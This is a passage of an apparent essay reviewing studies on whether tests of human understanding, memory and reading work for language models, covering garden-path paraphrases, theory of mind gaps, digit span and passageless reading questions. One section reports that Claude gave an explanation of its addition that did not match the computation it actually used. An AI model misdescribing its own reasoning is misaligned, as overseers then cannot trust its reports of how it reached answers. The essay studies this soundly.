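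Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks were not too hard for people, and present examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. But they chose these examples to make that point, so the examples don't show how much of the 27% or 40% consists of strange failures rather than ordinary ones.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that a person who could state the rule would never make the rhyming error. That is plausible for "out" and "soft", but nobody has measured it across the whole benchmark.

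Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from late 2025 or 2026 either, so the potemkin rates describe an older generation of models. The nearest recent evidence comes from different tasks in *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), which tested 21 models, including GPT-5.6 sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on newly coined Korean words. When a model couldn't define a word, it still chose the right word from four options to complete a sentence 85.9% of the time. The models did better at using these words than at defining them, although picking an option is easier than writing a definition, as Kim and colleagues point out. Similarly, people can often use words they know only from context but can't define.

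Another result from Kim and colleagues looks more like a potemkin. When they gave models a word's definition and asked how speakers had formed the word, commercial models improved only from 53.9% to 57.2% on words older than the models' training data. However, a definition may contain few clues about how a word was formed, so the small gain does not necessarily show a failure to apply the definition.

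*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tested GPT-6-astra and two other models on documents such as contracts, which often give familiar words special meanings. A model answered one contract question wrongly without the contract's definition and correctly with it. The score was 95% with explanations of terms that a model drafted from the document, and 71% with explanations that the models wrote from prior knowledge. So a definition in the text can change how a current model answers, which is what we would expect of a reader who understood it. But answering questions about a contract is very different from writing a poem or constructing a payoff table.

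### Paraphrases of misleading sentences

Asking for a paraphrase is another way of asking for an explanation, and models have a clear advantage over people because the original wording stays in front of them. Wahle found that models specially trained on types of paraphrase detected plagiarism more accurately than people, scoring 89.6% against 78.4% on cases from Wikipedia and 66.5% against 55.7% on scientific papers. These scores show that a model can compare texts well, but not that it has understood them, since a person who missed a copied passage may have understood it perfectly.

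A better test uses sentences that are easy to misread. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) studied garden-path sentences, whose beginnings lead readers to misread them. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," readers tend to think the man hunted the deer until they reach "ran" and have to revise. Many never revise fully and go on believing both that the deer ran and that the man hunted it.

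Native English speakers saw one sentence each, a word at a time, and then had five seconds to answer a question. They got 95.4% of the simple questions right, such as whether the deer ran into the woods. On misleading questions, such as whether the man hunted the deer, they were right only 37.0% of the time. Amouyal and colleagues varied the sentences to find out why:

- **Word order:** People did better when the clauses came in the other order, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted."
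- **Plausibility:** They did better when the noun was an unlikely object, such as a child instead of a deer. This had the largest effect.
- **Type of verb:** They did better with verbs such as "washed", which can mean that the boy washed himself.

Models made mistakes similar to people's. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%, and the next best, Gemma-2 27B, averaged 74%. Larger models were more like people in which items were hard for them. The similarity is surprising because the models had access to the whole sentence and no time limit. The keystone argument depends on models and people making some of the same mistakes, and they do, at least for these sentences.

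The scores are not directly comparable, because models saw several worked examples with correct answers, while people had two practice items and a sentence that vanished as they read it. The scoring also counts "yes" as wrong when the strictly correct answer is "not necessarily". If a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, readers can sensibly suppose that he is hunting the deer. Some of the errors, by people and models alike, may therefore be reasonable guesses about the situation rather than misreadings of the grammar. The sentences with "washed" avoid this problem, because their grammar means that the boy washed himself.

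Amouyal and colleagues then asked the models to paraphrase each sentence by splitting it in two. A correct answer would be "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Software checked that the answer had two sentences, that "hunted" appeared in only one, and that "deer" did not appear in that one. All the models split garden-path sentences correctly less often than the reordered versions, on which nearly all the models were more than 90% correct.

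The paraphrases also tracked comprehension from item to item. Given one sentence that a model paraphrased correctly and one that it got wrong, there was on average about a 70% chance that the model had assigned the right comprehension answer a higher probability for the correctly paraphrased sentence. This measure, called the AUC, averaged 0.696 and ranged from 0.595 to 0.774; it would be 0.5 if the two tasks were unrelated. Amouyal and colleagues call this strong prediction, but it seems moderate, and part of it may arise because garden-path sentences are harder on both tasks.

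Even so, not all paraphrase by models is copying. To split the sentence about the hunter, a model has to decide which verb the deer belongs to, and having the exact words doesn't settle that. Replacing "hunted" with "stalked" requires no such decision. Splitting the reordered sentence requires hardly any, because a model can cut it at "while". Whether a paraphrase is evidence of understanding therefore depends on whether someone who had misunderstood the sentence could have produced it.

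This part of the study had no human participants, but in an earlier experiment people who paraphrased such sentences often wrote paraphrases like "The boy washed the dog and the dog barked". Amouyal and colleagues also had the image generator DALL-E 3 draw the sentences. Given "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", it drew a boy washing a dog, and it made this kind of mistake less often when the clauses came in the other order. The drawings agree with the other results, but a different system produced them, so they don't show whether any one model's answers, paraphrases and drawings are consistent with one another.

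### Explaining a sum

Teachers ask pupils to explain their working because the explanation normally describes the method that produced the answer, and so helps predict which other problems the pupil will get right. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a case in which a model's explanation did not describe the method it had used.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to add 36 and 59. To trace the computation, researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal steps using units that are easier to interpret, then calculated how much each unit contributed to later ones. One pathway in the model estimated that the sum was around 92, another used only the last digits to determine that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95.

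When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. That is a correct way to add, but Claude had instead combined an estimate with a final digit. The tracing method gives only an approximate picture of the network, but the two procedures differ enough that some inaccuracy would not change this conclusion.

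This case undermines the inference that a model uses the method it describes. It is not a potemkin, because both the sum and the explanation of addition were right. If a pupil describes carrying, a teacher can expect correct answers on longer sums and knows what kind of mistake to look for. Claude's description supports neither expectation, because a method that combines a rough estimate with a last digit may fail on different sums than carrying does. To support a claim about a model's method, we need evidence from its computation or its pattern of errors.

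Claude's use of an estimate also doesn't show that it can't really add. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the "heuristic exclusion fallacy". A rough rule may be unreliable by itself but accurate in combination with another. They also describe a more general mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, where the same 28 neurons help the model add numbers, work out which month falls eight months after June, and answer similar questions about weekdays and hours. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, this breadth matters more than whether humans use the same method.

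### Stating a belief and predicting what follows

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people, similarly pair saying what a character believes with predicting what the character will do. Someone may be able to do the first but not the second. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured this difference in three fairly small models.

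SimpleToM is a collection of two-sentence stories in which a character does not know something important, such as that an item of food has a hidden defect. For each story, a model must say whether the character is aware of the problem, what the character will do next and whether an action is reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the reasonableness questions.

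Each question has two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model scored 28.9%, which means it systematically preferred the wrong answer. It often predicted behaviour as if the character knew about the problem, just after saying that the character didn't. On questions about reasonableness, a model called GPT-oss-20B was right only 3.1% of the time. These errors may come from a tendency to judge the character by what the reader knows.

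Saxena and colleagues tried to close the gap. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Also training it briefly on an answered question, and undoing that training before each new set of questions, raised this to 69.7%. Showing the model an answered question in the prompt brought accuracy on behaviour to 66.0%, but accuracy on reasonableness fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

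The recovery suggests that the model sometimes failed because it didn't use information it had. But 63.2% is only 13 points better than guessing, and an answered example may also reveal which kind of answer tends to be correct. Saxena and colleagues caution that recovery doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

On a harder benchmark, DynToM, where mental states change over the course of a story, the models received tables that correctly listed those states. Llama still scored 22.0%, and the best of the three models scored 42.2%, so having the right information written down was not enough for them to do well. On a third benchmark, OpenToM, the gap ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero, so there was not always a gap to close.

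These models have at most about 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the largest models. They also note a similar gap in some people with certain clinical conditions, who can identify what others believe but fail to use it to predict behaviour. The gap is a problem for testers because they can usually assume that the people they test don't have it, but they have to check for it in a model.

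### Missing understanding or poor coordination

Researchers who accept that language models can explain a principle yet fail to apply it disagree about what this means. Mancoridis and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of understanding. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the problem to the models' architecture, where it says explaining a principle and applying it happen on separate, unconnected pathways. It calls this "computational split-brain syndrome".

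Queloz and Beckmann accept much of this description but draw a different conclusion. They call language models polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel and contribute to each output. People's brains also do many things at once, but a person who can explain something can usually also apply it and correct mistakes in it. In a model, each of these abilities may depend on a different mechanism. On this view, GPT-4o had some understanding of ABAB rhyme, because it could explain the scheme and identify the error, but its mechanisms were not coordinated enough for that understanding to control the poem.

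There is evidence that this happens in some systems. In one experiment, models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms overwhelmed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. In another, a small model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan sometimes made impossible turns, and its developers concluded that it had not learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from inside the model and found that the model made errors because it lost track of the taxi's position on the map.

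But nobody has done the same for GPT-4o and its rhymes. Queloz and Beckmann concede that behaviour alone can't show whether the relevant mechanism was absent, inactive, misapplied or overridden, so their reading is a possible explanation of the potemkin results that still needs testing. Without such tests, a defender could attribute any failure to a competent mechanism that other mechanisms overrode. Competing mechanisms would explain why GPT-4o so often rejected its own examples, but they explain less about DeepSeek-R1, which was consistent and still made many mistakes.

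The splits can shrink, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed architectural barrier. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured how well models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, both by the probabilities they assign and by their answers when asked directly. In the languages with the most training text, the difference between the two measures fell from 0.228 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.038 in the largest. In languages with little training text, the difference was small at every model size, but only because the models were close to guessing on both measures. Reminders in the theory of mind study also reduced a split without any change to the model.

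Which reading is correct affects what a developer should do next. If a mechanism is missing, the model needs to learn something new, but if it is present and overridden, a reminder, more time to reason or further training in using it may be enough. Under either reading, a correct definition on a test is evidence only that the model can define the term. Finding out whether it can also write the poem requires having it write some.

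## Experiments with memory tests: recall and span

Psychologists use memory tests to learn more than how much a person can remember. Someone who can retell a passage has probably understood it, people who can hold many items in mind tend to reason well, and the mistakes people make give clues about how their memory works. Language models have taken many of the same tests, and their scores range from perfect to far below what a person with pencil and paper would get.

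### Digit span

In a digit span test, the examiner reads out a list of digits and the person repeats it. People manage about seven digits on average, or about five when they have to repeat the list in reverse order. Reversal partly tests working memory, the ability to keep information in mind and use it.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave a set of such tests to six open models from 2024. These were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used 30 variants of the prompt. None of the six was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The table gives average accuracy, with rough human estimates from separate published studies.

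| Test | What the test-taker does | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | Repeats 50 digits | About 0% | 99–100% |
| Backward digit span | Reverses 15 digits | About 0% | 0–83% |
| Operation span | Checks sums while remembering a number after each | 53% | 92–99% |
| Reading span | Judges sentences while remembering a word after each | 48% | 66–98% |
| 2-back | Decides whether each letter matches the one two places earlier | 91% | 68–89% |
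| 3-back | The same, three places earlier | 75% | 67–85% |

All six models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, and de Langis and colleagues never found a length at which the models failed. Repeating digits in reverse was much harder. Qwen2 7B reversed none of the 15-digit lists correctly, yet it had the best 2-back and 3-back scores of the six. These tests don't seem to measure a single capacity in models, though six models are too few to be sure.

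### The open-book objection

One objection is that these tests don't measure memory in a language model, because the test material stays in its context window throughout. This is true of forward digit span, where a perfect score shows only that the model can copy.

Models often do poorly even when the answer is in the context. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested models on information that is repeatedly updated, like the blood pressure readings on a patient's chart. They gave each of 46 categories, such as "tools" or "landform", a new word between 3 and 400 times, with the updates in mixed order. The model then had to give the latest word in every category.

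Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. At 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models scored 0%, while the largest models stayed fairly accurate. Wrong answers were mostly earlier words from the same category, although at high loads models increasingly gave words that had never appeared.

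Developers often test retrieval from long contexts by hiding one fact in a long text. Longer texts make the fact harder to find, but they may also contain more similar items that interfere with retrieval. To separate the effects of length and interference, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two categories to less than 5% with 46. Across 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, but maximum context length made no significant difference.

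Telling a model to forget the earlier words barely helped, and its wrong answers then clustered among the words just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange in which the model seemed to have answered already worked much better. With this trick, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. These tests ended in May 2025, so newer models may well handle more updates.

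Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1 also had trouble with similar items. The model studied invented pairs of objects and locations, then judged whether each test pair was old or new. Some of the new pairs recombined objects and locations from the study list. As the number of locations per object rose from 1 to 20, the model still recognised at least 97% of the old pairs, but the share of recombined pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 17% to 53%.

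N-back tasks, such as 2-back and 3-back, give similar results. An early study concluded from GPT-3.5's scores that the model could hold about three items in memory, much like a person. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) suggests instead that models may do the wrong task. Even with detailed instructions and demonstrations, weak models made errors consistent with counting back the wrong number of places. Models such as GPT-3.5 began with the right task and drifted away from it. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, misunderstanding the instructions is an auxiliary factor, and a low score caused by it is weak evidence about memory.

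However, misunderstanding doesn't explain everything. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters and checked which rule best fitted their answers. The correct rule fitted best in 76 of 90 cases, and the exceptions were all small models at 4-back or beyond. Yet median d′, a measure of how well a test-taker can tell matches from non-matches (0 means not at all), fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back.

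The models were especially likely to accept lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. In the 2-back task, they accepted a median of 79% of lures one place away from the correct position, but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

The open-book comparison is only half right. Nothing in a model's context fades, so these tests don't measure how long it retains information. But they do measure whether it can pick out the right item among similar ones and use it, which a nurse with the chart in hand would do by reading the last line.

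### From span to reasoning

In people, working memory capacity correlates with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A psychologist who knows that someone has a large span can therefore expect that person to reason somewhat better. De Langis and colleagues looked for a similar connection in models, using two tests of mental control.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the test-taker matches cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only whether each choice was right, and changes the rule without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right. With instructions close to those people receive, the six models got between 12% and 32% right. Choosing one of the three rules at random each time would give about 33%. Spelling out a strategy in the prompt helped some models, but the best result was 52%.

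In the flanker task, the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the others. In "BBCBB", the C requires one response and the surrounding letters require the other. People respond correctly to 93% to 96% of such conflicting strings, while the models responded correctly to 40% to 60%. Guessing between the two responses would give 50%.

The inference from span to reasoning therefore fails for these models. A person who could repeat 50 digits would have an exceptional memory, and nobody would expect them to sort cards at random. The inference would still fail even if newer models can sort cards well, because the 2024 models had the same large span and could not.

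Results from these six models can't show whether models with larger spans reason better. All six had practically the same forward span, so forward span can't predict any difference between them. On the other span tests, larger models tended to do better (the correlation between parameter count and average span was .82). Since larger models are usually better at many things, a link between span and reasoning could simply reflect size.

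In the study, a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B got 91% of conflicting flanker strings right, compared with 47% for the ordinary version. The task is to identify one letter while ignoring the distracting letters around it, and the reasoning version wrote hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) to do so. But reasoning versions showed no consistent gain in backward digit span or reading span.

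### From errors to a memory system

Psychologists often learn more from mistakes than from correct answers. In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, for example, people study a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", and many are later sure that it included "sleep". *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) puts the rate of this error at about 55%. One explanation is that people store the gist of a list as well as the words, and "sleep" fits the gist.

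Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a study list of 120 words. The list combined eight shorter lists, each made of words related to a theme word that was left out. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, but it also accepted as studied 11.4% of the missing theme words, compared with 5.3% of other new words. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rejected every theme word.

Cao and colleagues count GPT-4.1's result as a human-like false memory. That seems generous, because the rate is about a fifth of the human one, the test used only eight theme words, and two of the three models showed no effect. The lists have also been in print since 1995, so a model may have trained on descriptions of how they work.

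A rate that did match people's would not prove much either. *The Geometry of Forgetting* reports a simulation with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The simulation counted a word as recognised if its similarity score passed a threshold set to reject every unrelated word. It accepted 58.3% of the theme words, very close to the human rate. The exact figure might change with a different embedding model, since this one was designed for sentences. But a similarity threshold reproduced the error despite being very unlike human memory.

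An experiment modelled on the memory researcher Endel Tulving's work shows how similar scores can arise for different reasons. In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave Mistral 7B a list of 48 common words, followed by 32 cue words. Eight cues were on the list, eight were strongly associated with a listed word, eight rhymed with one and eight were unrelated. In the recognition task, the model had to say whether the cue was on the list. In the recall task, it had to produce a listed word that the cue brought to mind. The list was either in the same prompt as the cue (immediate) or at the start of a longer conversation (delayed).

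| Task and cue | People, immediate | Model, immediate | People, delayed | Model, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition: cue on the list | 78% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| Recognition: unrelated cue (wrongly accepted) | 8% | 0% | 18% | 41% |
| Recall: cue on the list | 69% | 46% | 60% | 0% |
| Recall: associated cue | 54% | 49% | 37% | 40% |

The model made no errors in immediate recognition. After the delay, it accepted listed and unlisted words at about the same rate. In delayed recall, it never produced a listed word when the cue was that word itself, but it scored 40% with associated cues, slightly better than people.

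That 40% probably doesn't reflect human-like memory. Chauvet noticed that in delayed recall the model mostly gave good associates of the cue, whether or not they were on the list. Since the listed words were strong associates of the cues, a model that had never received the list would also have named some of them. When Chauvet asked for the first word, the second word and so on after the delay, the model gave an unrelated list, in one run a series of fruits. He suggests that limited context length may be the cause. If the list had dropped out of the model's input, the delayed test measured general knowledge of word associations rather than memory of the list. This was one small model, but the same problem could affect any recall test that uses predictable words.

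Even when models and people make the same mistakes, those mistakes may have several causes. Gong compared two explanations of the errors on n-back lures. These models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier in the text. The model might attend to the wrong letter, or it might attend to the right one while information about other letters interferes with the decision. Both explanations predict the same errors, so Gong couldn't decide between them from behaviour alone.

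Gong therefore looked inside the models. The most important attention components had failed to locate the right letter in only 16% of the true matches that models missed at 2-back. Sharpening their attention raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of the competing letters raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and task. These results favour interference as the explanation for the models' errors. Interference is also a leading explanation of human lure errors.

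A two-layer transformer trained specifically on n-back showed no decline from 1-back to 6-back, so the human-like decline isn't built into every transformer. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, earlier information disrupted memory for later information more than the reverse. People typically show the opposite pattern in experiments where they learn pairs of items.

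### From recall to understanding

For text in a model's context, the inference from good recall to understanding fails. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, used a short story in which Mary reads a list of words, such as "patience, notion, movie", has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. They measured how much better the model predicted the words the second time:

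retrieval = 1 − (loss on the repeated word / loss on its first appearance)

The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the word, so retrieval is near 100% if the model is almost certain what comes next. Even models with 14 million parameters, tiny by current standards, reached about 80%, and most larger ones were close to 100%. The ability appeared after about 1% of training. Yet at the end of training, even the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, failed some tests of logical and common-sense reasoning. Armeni and colleagues conclude that retrieving words from the context is necessary but not sufficient for such tasks. For this kind of recall, q, the share of those without understanding who pass anyway, must be close to 100%.

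Meaning made some difference when the retrieval ability was just emerging. Models then retrieved concrete nouns such as "whisky" better than abstract ones such as "oneness", as people do in some memory tasks. This advantage had nearly disappeared by the end of training in all but the smallest models.

Cao and colleagues compared meaningful with meaningless material more directly. GPT-4.1 studied facts of the form "The person is in the location", with either ordinary words or nonsense strings for the person and the location. Its recognition accuracy fell only from 99.4% with words to 96.8% with nonsense strings. A tester could hardly tell from such a score whether the material made sense to the model.

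Recalling text from training is different because the text is not in the prompt. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training open Pythia models after inserting 100 new texts into the data at controlled intervals. They also made a version of each text with its tokens in random order. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical models without the inserted texts.

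After one exposure, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could continue an ordinary text word for word for at most about 12 tokens, and a scrambled one for at most about 5. After 20 or 40 exposures, models reproduced longer stretches. They also reproduced more of the ordinary texts than the scrambled ones at five of the six stages and sizes tested. Models that had trained for longer memorised more.

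This looks like the human advantage for meaningful material, and may have a partly similar cause. The models seem to store some of a text and reconstruct the rest from what they have learned about language. In one analysis, a model not trained on the inserted texts could predict about a quarter of the tokens memorised by its counterpart that was.

But scrambling a text destroys its grammar as well as its meaning. A model can predict a closing bracket, or the usual end of a common phrase, without understanding the passage. Bransford and Johnson gave every listener the same sentences and scored the ideas they recalled. Huang and colleagues instead counted exact matches, and a pupil can recite a poem word for word without understanding it.

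A fairer test of the human inference would be to train one copy of a model on a hard-to-follow passage with its title and another copy on the same passage without it, then count the ideas each could reproduce. The passage would have to be new, because the one about washing clothes is in so many psychology textbooks that the model may already have seen it.

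## Experiments that withhold the passage: reading comprehension

A simple check on a reading test is to leave out the passage. If test-takers then do no better than guessing, their correct answers with the passage must come from reading it. Researchers were already testing pupils this way in the 1960s, and have since repeatedly found that people can answer many of the questions without the passage.

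### Students without the passage

The best-known experiments used the SAT, the American college entrance test. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 197 college students. The students scored well above chance on reading questions without seeing the passages. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were normally hard tended to be hard without the passage too.

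In 1994 Katz and Lautenschlager compared the old SAT with its replacement, the SAT-I. Students without passages got 36% of the questions right on the old test and 43% on the new one, according to FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002). Each question had five options, so guessing would have given 20%. FairTest campaigns against the SAT, but researchers found a similar result on the Nelson–Denny test, which psychologists use to help diagnose reading disorders in adults. *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test* (Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2013) reports that 115 undergraduates got about 44% of its five-option questions right without the passages.

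To find out how students do this, Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave questions without passages to verbally able pupils at eight secondary schools and then asked about their strategies. The pupils most often reported choosing answers consistent with the other questions, or working out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and answers. These strategies were also the most successful. They take some skill, and are similar to what a reader would do if part of a text were missing.

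Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reported that the researchers compared these 350 pupils, who did not have the passages, with 10,000 students who did. On some questions, the share of correct answers differed by as much as 21 percentage points. Passages may help more than this suggests, because the group without them was unusually able.

In another experiment, in 1991, Katz and two colleagues jumbled the order of the questions. By FairTest's account students did not do significantly worse, so clues from neighbouring questions may matter less. The researchers suggested that students may share cultural knowledge with the people who write the questions. Prior knowledge does seem to matter on the Nelson–Denny test, where Ready and colleagues' students got about 55% of the science questions right but about 30% of the humanities questions. The current digital SAT has only one question per passage,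 according to College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* Students therefore can't compare questions about the same passage, but they can still use what they already know.

### The dispute over the SAT

Katz and colleagues concluded that SAT reading scores depend substantially on things unrelated to understanding the passages. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, compared results with and without passages on two versions of the new test and judged more than 60% of the questions to be flawed. Scores without the passages again correlated strongly with verbal SAT scores.

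Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, defended the test. They used 65 variables, 46 describing the passage and 19 describing the question, to predict how hard each question was. The passage variables accounted for much of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, while the question variables accounted for little. If students ignored the passages, a passage's features should hardly affect how hard its questions are.

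How well such variables predict difficulty depends on the type of question. In *The Prediction of SAT Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages*, they accounted for 46% to 59% of the variation in difficulty among main-idea questions, but only 21% to 29% across 285 questions of three types.

Katz's group responded in 1995 with *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, stressing the high correlation between scores with and without passages. But Katz's group was explaining why some students score higher than others, while Freedle and Kostin were explaining why some questions are harder. A difficult passage could make its questions harder for everyone without changing how the students rank.

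The correlation doesn't show that students who had the passages ignored them, either. Good readers tend to know more words and facts, so they would probably do better with or without the passages, even if everyone who had a passage read it carefully. In Ready and colleagues' study, students with verbal comprehension scores above 120 (where the average is 100) answered 18 or 19 of the 38 questions correctly without passages, while those who scored 100 or below answered 13 or 14 correctly.

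For most people, then, a question that actually tests knowledge still gives some idea of how well they read. The exceptions are people whose knowledge and reading ability don't match. Ready and colleagues describe an earlier study of the Gray Oral Reading Test, in which children without the passages did better than chance on 56 of 65 questions. Children with a reading disorder did as well as other children on these 56 questions, and worse only on questions that required the passage.

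A language model, with its much wider knowledge, could be a more extreme case of the same mismatch.

### Models without the passage

In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained the language model ELECTRA on three collections of reading questions with four options each. For each collection, they trained one version with the passages and one without. On RACE++, a set of English exam questions for Chinese high school students, the version with passages got 85% right and the version without got 57%. The version without passages also got 54% on a different collection, about everyday situations, so it had learned more than patterns specific to one exam.

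Sometimes a test-taker without the passage can't identify the answer but can rule out some options. One question required the name of Mina's sister, and the options were Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Most people would rule out David. To measure how much a question gives away, Liusie and colleagues calculated the effective number of options from the probabilities p that the model assigned to the answers:

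N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

If the model assigns equal probability to all four options, N is 4. If it assigns zero to David and equal probability to the other three, N is 3. If it assigns all the probability to one answer, N is 1.

They then gave questions without passages to three graduate students. The students averaged 92% on the 100 questions where the model without passages was most certain, and 32% on the 100 where it was least certain. The passages that most reduced the model's uncertainty also helped the students most, raising their accuracy by about 70 points, compared with less than 25 points for the passages that made the least difference to the model.

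When a model can answer a question without reading the passage, a well-educated person usually can too. The weakness is in the questions, and it affects any test-taker with enough background knowledge.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) withheld even the question, giving four language models only the answer options from three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. These benchmarks have no passages, but the experiment likewise removes text needed to answer as intended. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, where people had written the correct answers and a model had written the wrong ones. Differences in style may have shown which answers were correct.

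Contamination is another possible explanation. To test for it, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, so that only a model that had memorised the letter could do well. They also tried blank options and no options at all. The models beat the baseline only once in these tests, and barely. Memorised answer letters are therefore an unlikely explanation, though a model could still have trained on the same questions with the options in another order.

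The models may instead have done something similar to what Powers and Wilson's pupils described. When Balepur and colleagues had the models guess the missing question and then answer it, the models scored about as well as when they simply chose an option. The researchers examined 43 cases from a science benchmark in which Llama 2 had chosen the right answer and its guessed question had an answer among the options. In 42% of these, the guess meant the same as the original question. Working out the question from the options is good reasoning, but the benchmark's designers did not set out to measure it.

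Larger models tended to do better with only the options, so today's models can probably answer more questions this way than the models of 2024 could. Checks for contamination don't remove the problem. *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans* concludes that GPT-4 at least matched people on a test of understanding stories, and then considers its results on harder reading questions from the SAT and two graduate admission tests. OpenAI, which develops GPT-4, had checked its training data for those tests, but that check can't rule out answers that came from general knowledge or from the options.

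### How much the passage adds

Suppose a student and a model each get 95 of 100 questions right with the passages, but without them the student gets 30 right and the model gets 60. Reading the passages can then account for at most 65 points of the student's score and 35 points of the model's. If the pass mark were 60, the model could pass without the passages.

Some of the correct answers without passages are lucky guesses. If test-takers either know an answer or choose at random among m options, their score s depends on the share k that they know:

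s = k + (1 − k) / m, so k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Corrected for guessing among four options, the student's score without the passages is about 7% and the model's is about 47%. The table shows the published results with the same correction.

| Test | Test-takers | Options | Right without passages | Known without passages (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAT | College students | 5 | 36% | 20% |
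| SAT-I | College students | 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Nelson–Denny | College students | 5 | 44% | 30% |
| RACE++ (school English exams) | ELECTRA | 4 | 57% | 43% |
| COSMOSQA (everyday situations) | ELECTRA | 4 | 69% | 58% |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | ELECTRA | 4 | 52% | 36% |

These estimates are rough, because the formula ignores test-takers who can rule out David but can't choose among the rest. They also don't show that models need passages less than people do. The tests are different, and ELECTRA had been trained on thousands of questions without passages, while the students had presumably never practised on any. A fair comparison would require giving people and models the same questions, both with and without the passages.

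The model in the example may have used the passages for all 95 answers, just as a person who already knows the answer to a question may still look it up in the passage. Leaving luck aside, it must have used them for at least 35 questions, because it got at least that many right only with the passage. The passages can have added at most 35 to its score.

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) makes the same point about questions that models can answer from the options alone. Balepur and Rudinger searched six common-sense benchmarks for pairs of questions that could share the same two options, to test whether models still rely on the options when they have the question. In one pair, the options were "the sun" and "the rain", and each was the answer to one of the questions, so a model that ignored the questions could do no better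 than chance.

They collected 820 such questions and tested 12 models. If some models owed their high scores on the original benchmarks to the answer options, those models should have fallen in the ranking. The ranking hardly changed. Its agreement with the original, measured by a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten.

Balepur and Rudinger conclude that high rankings on these benchmarks don't come mainly from exploiting the answer options. The unchanged ranking is good evidence that no model relied on the options much more than the others did. It is weaker evidence about how much they all relied on them, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model lost a similar number of points. A model that can answer without the question doesn't necessarily ignore the question when it has one.

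### Passages that a model can't already know

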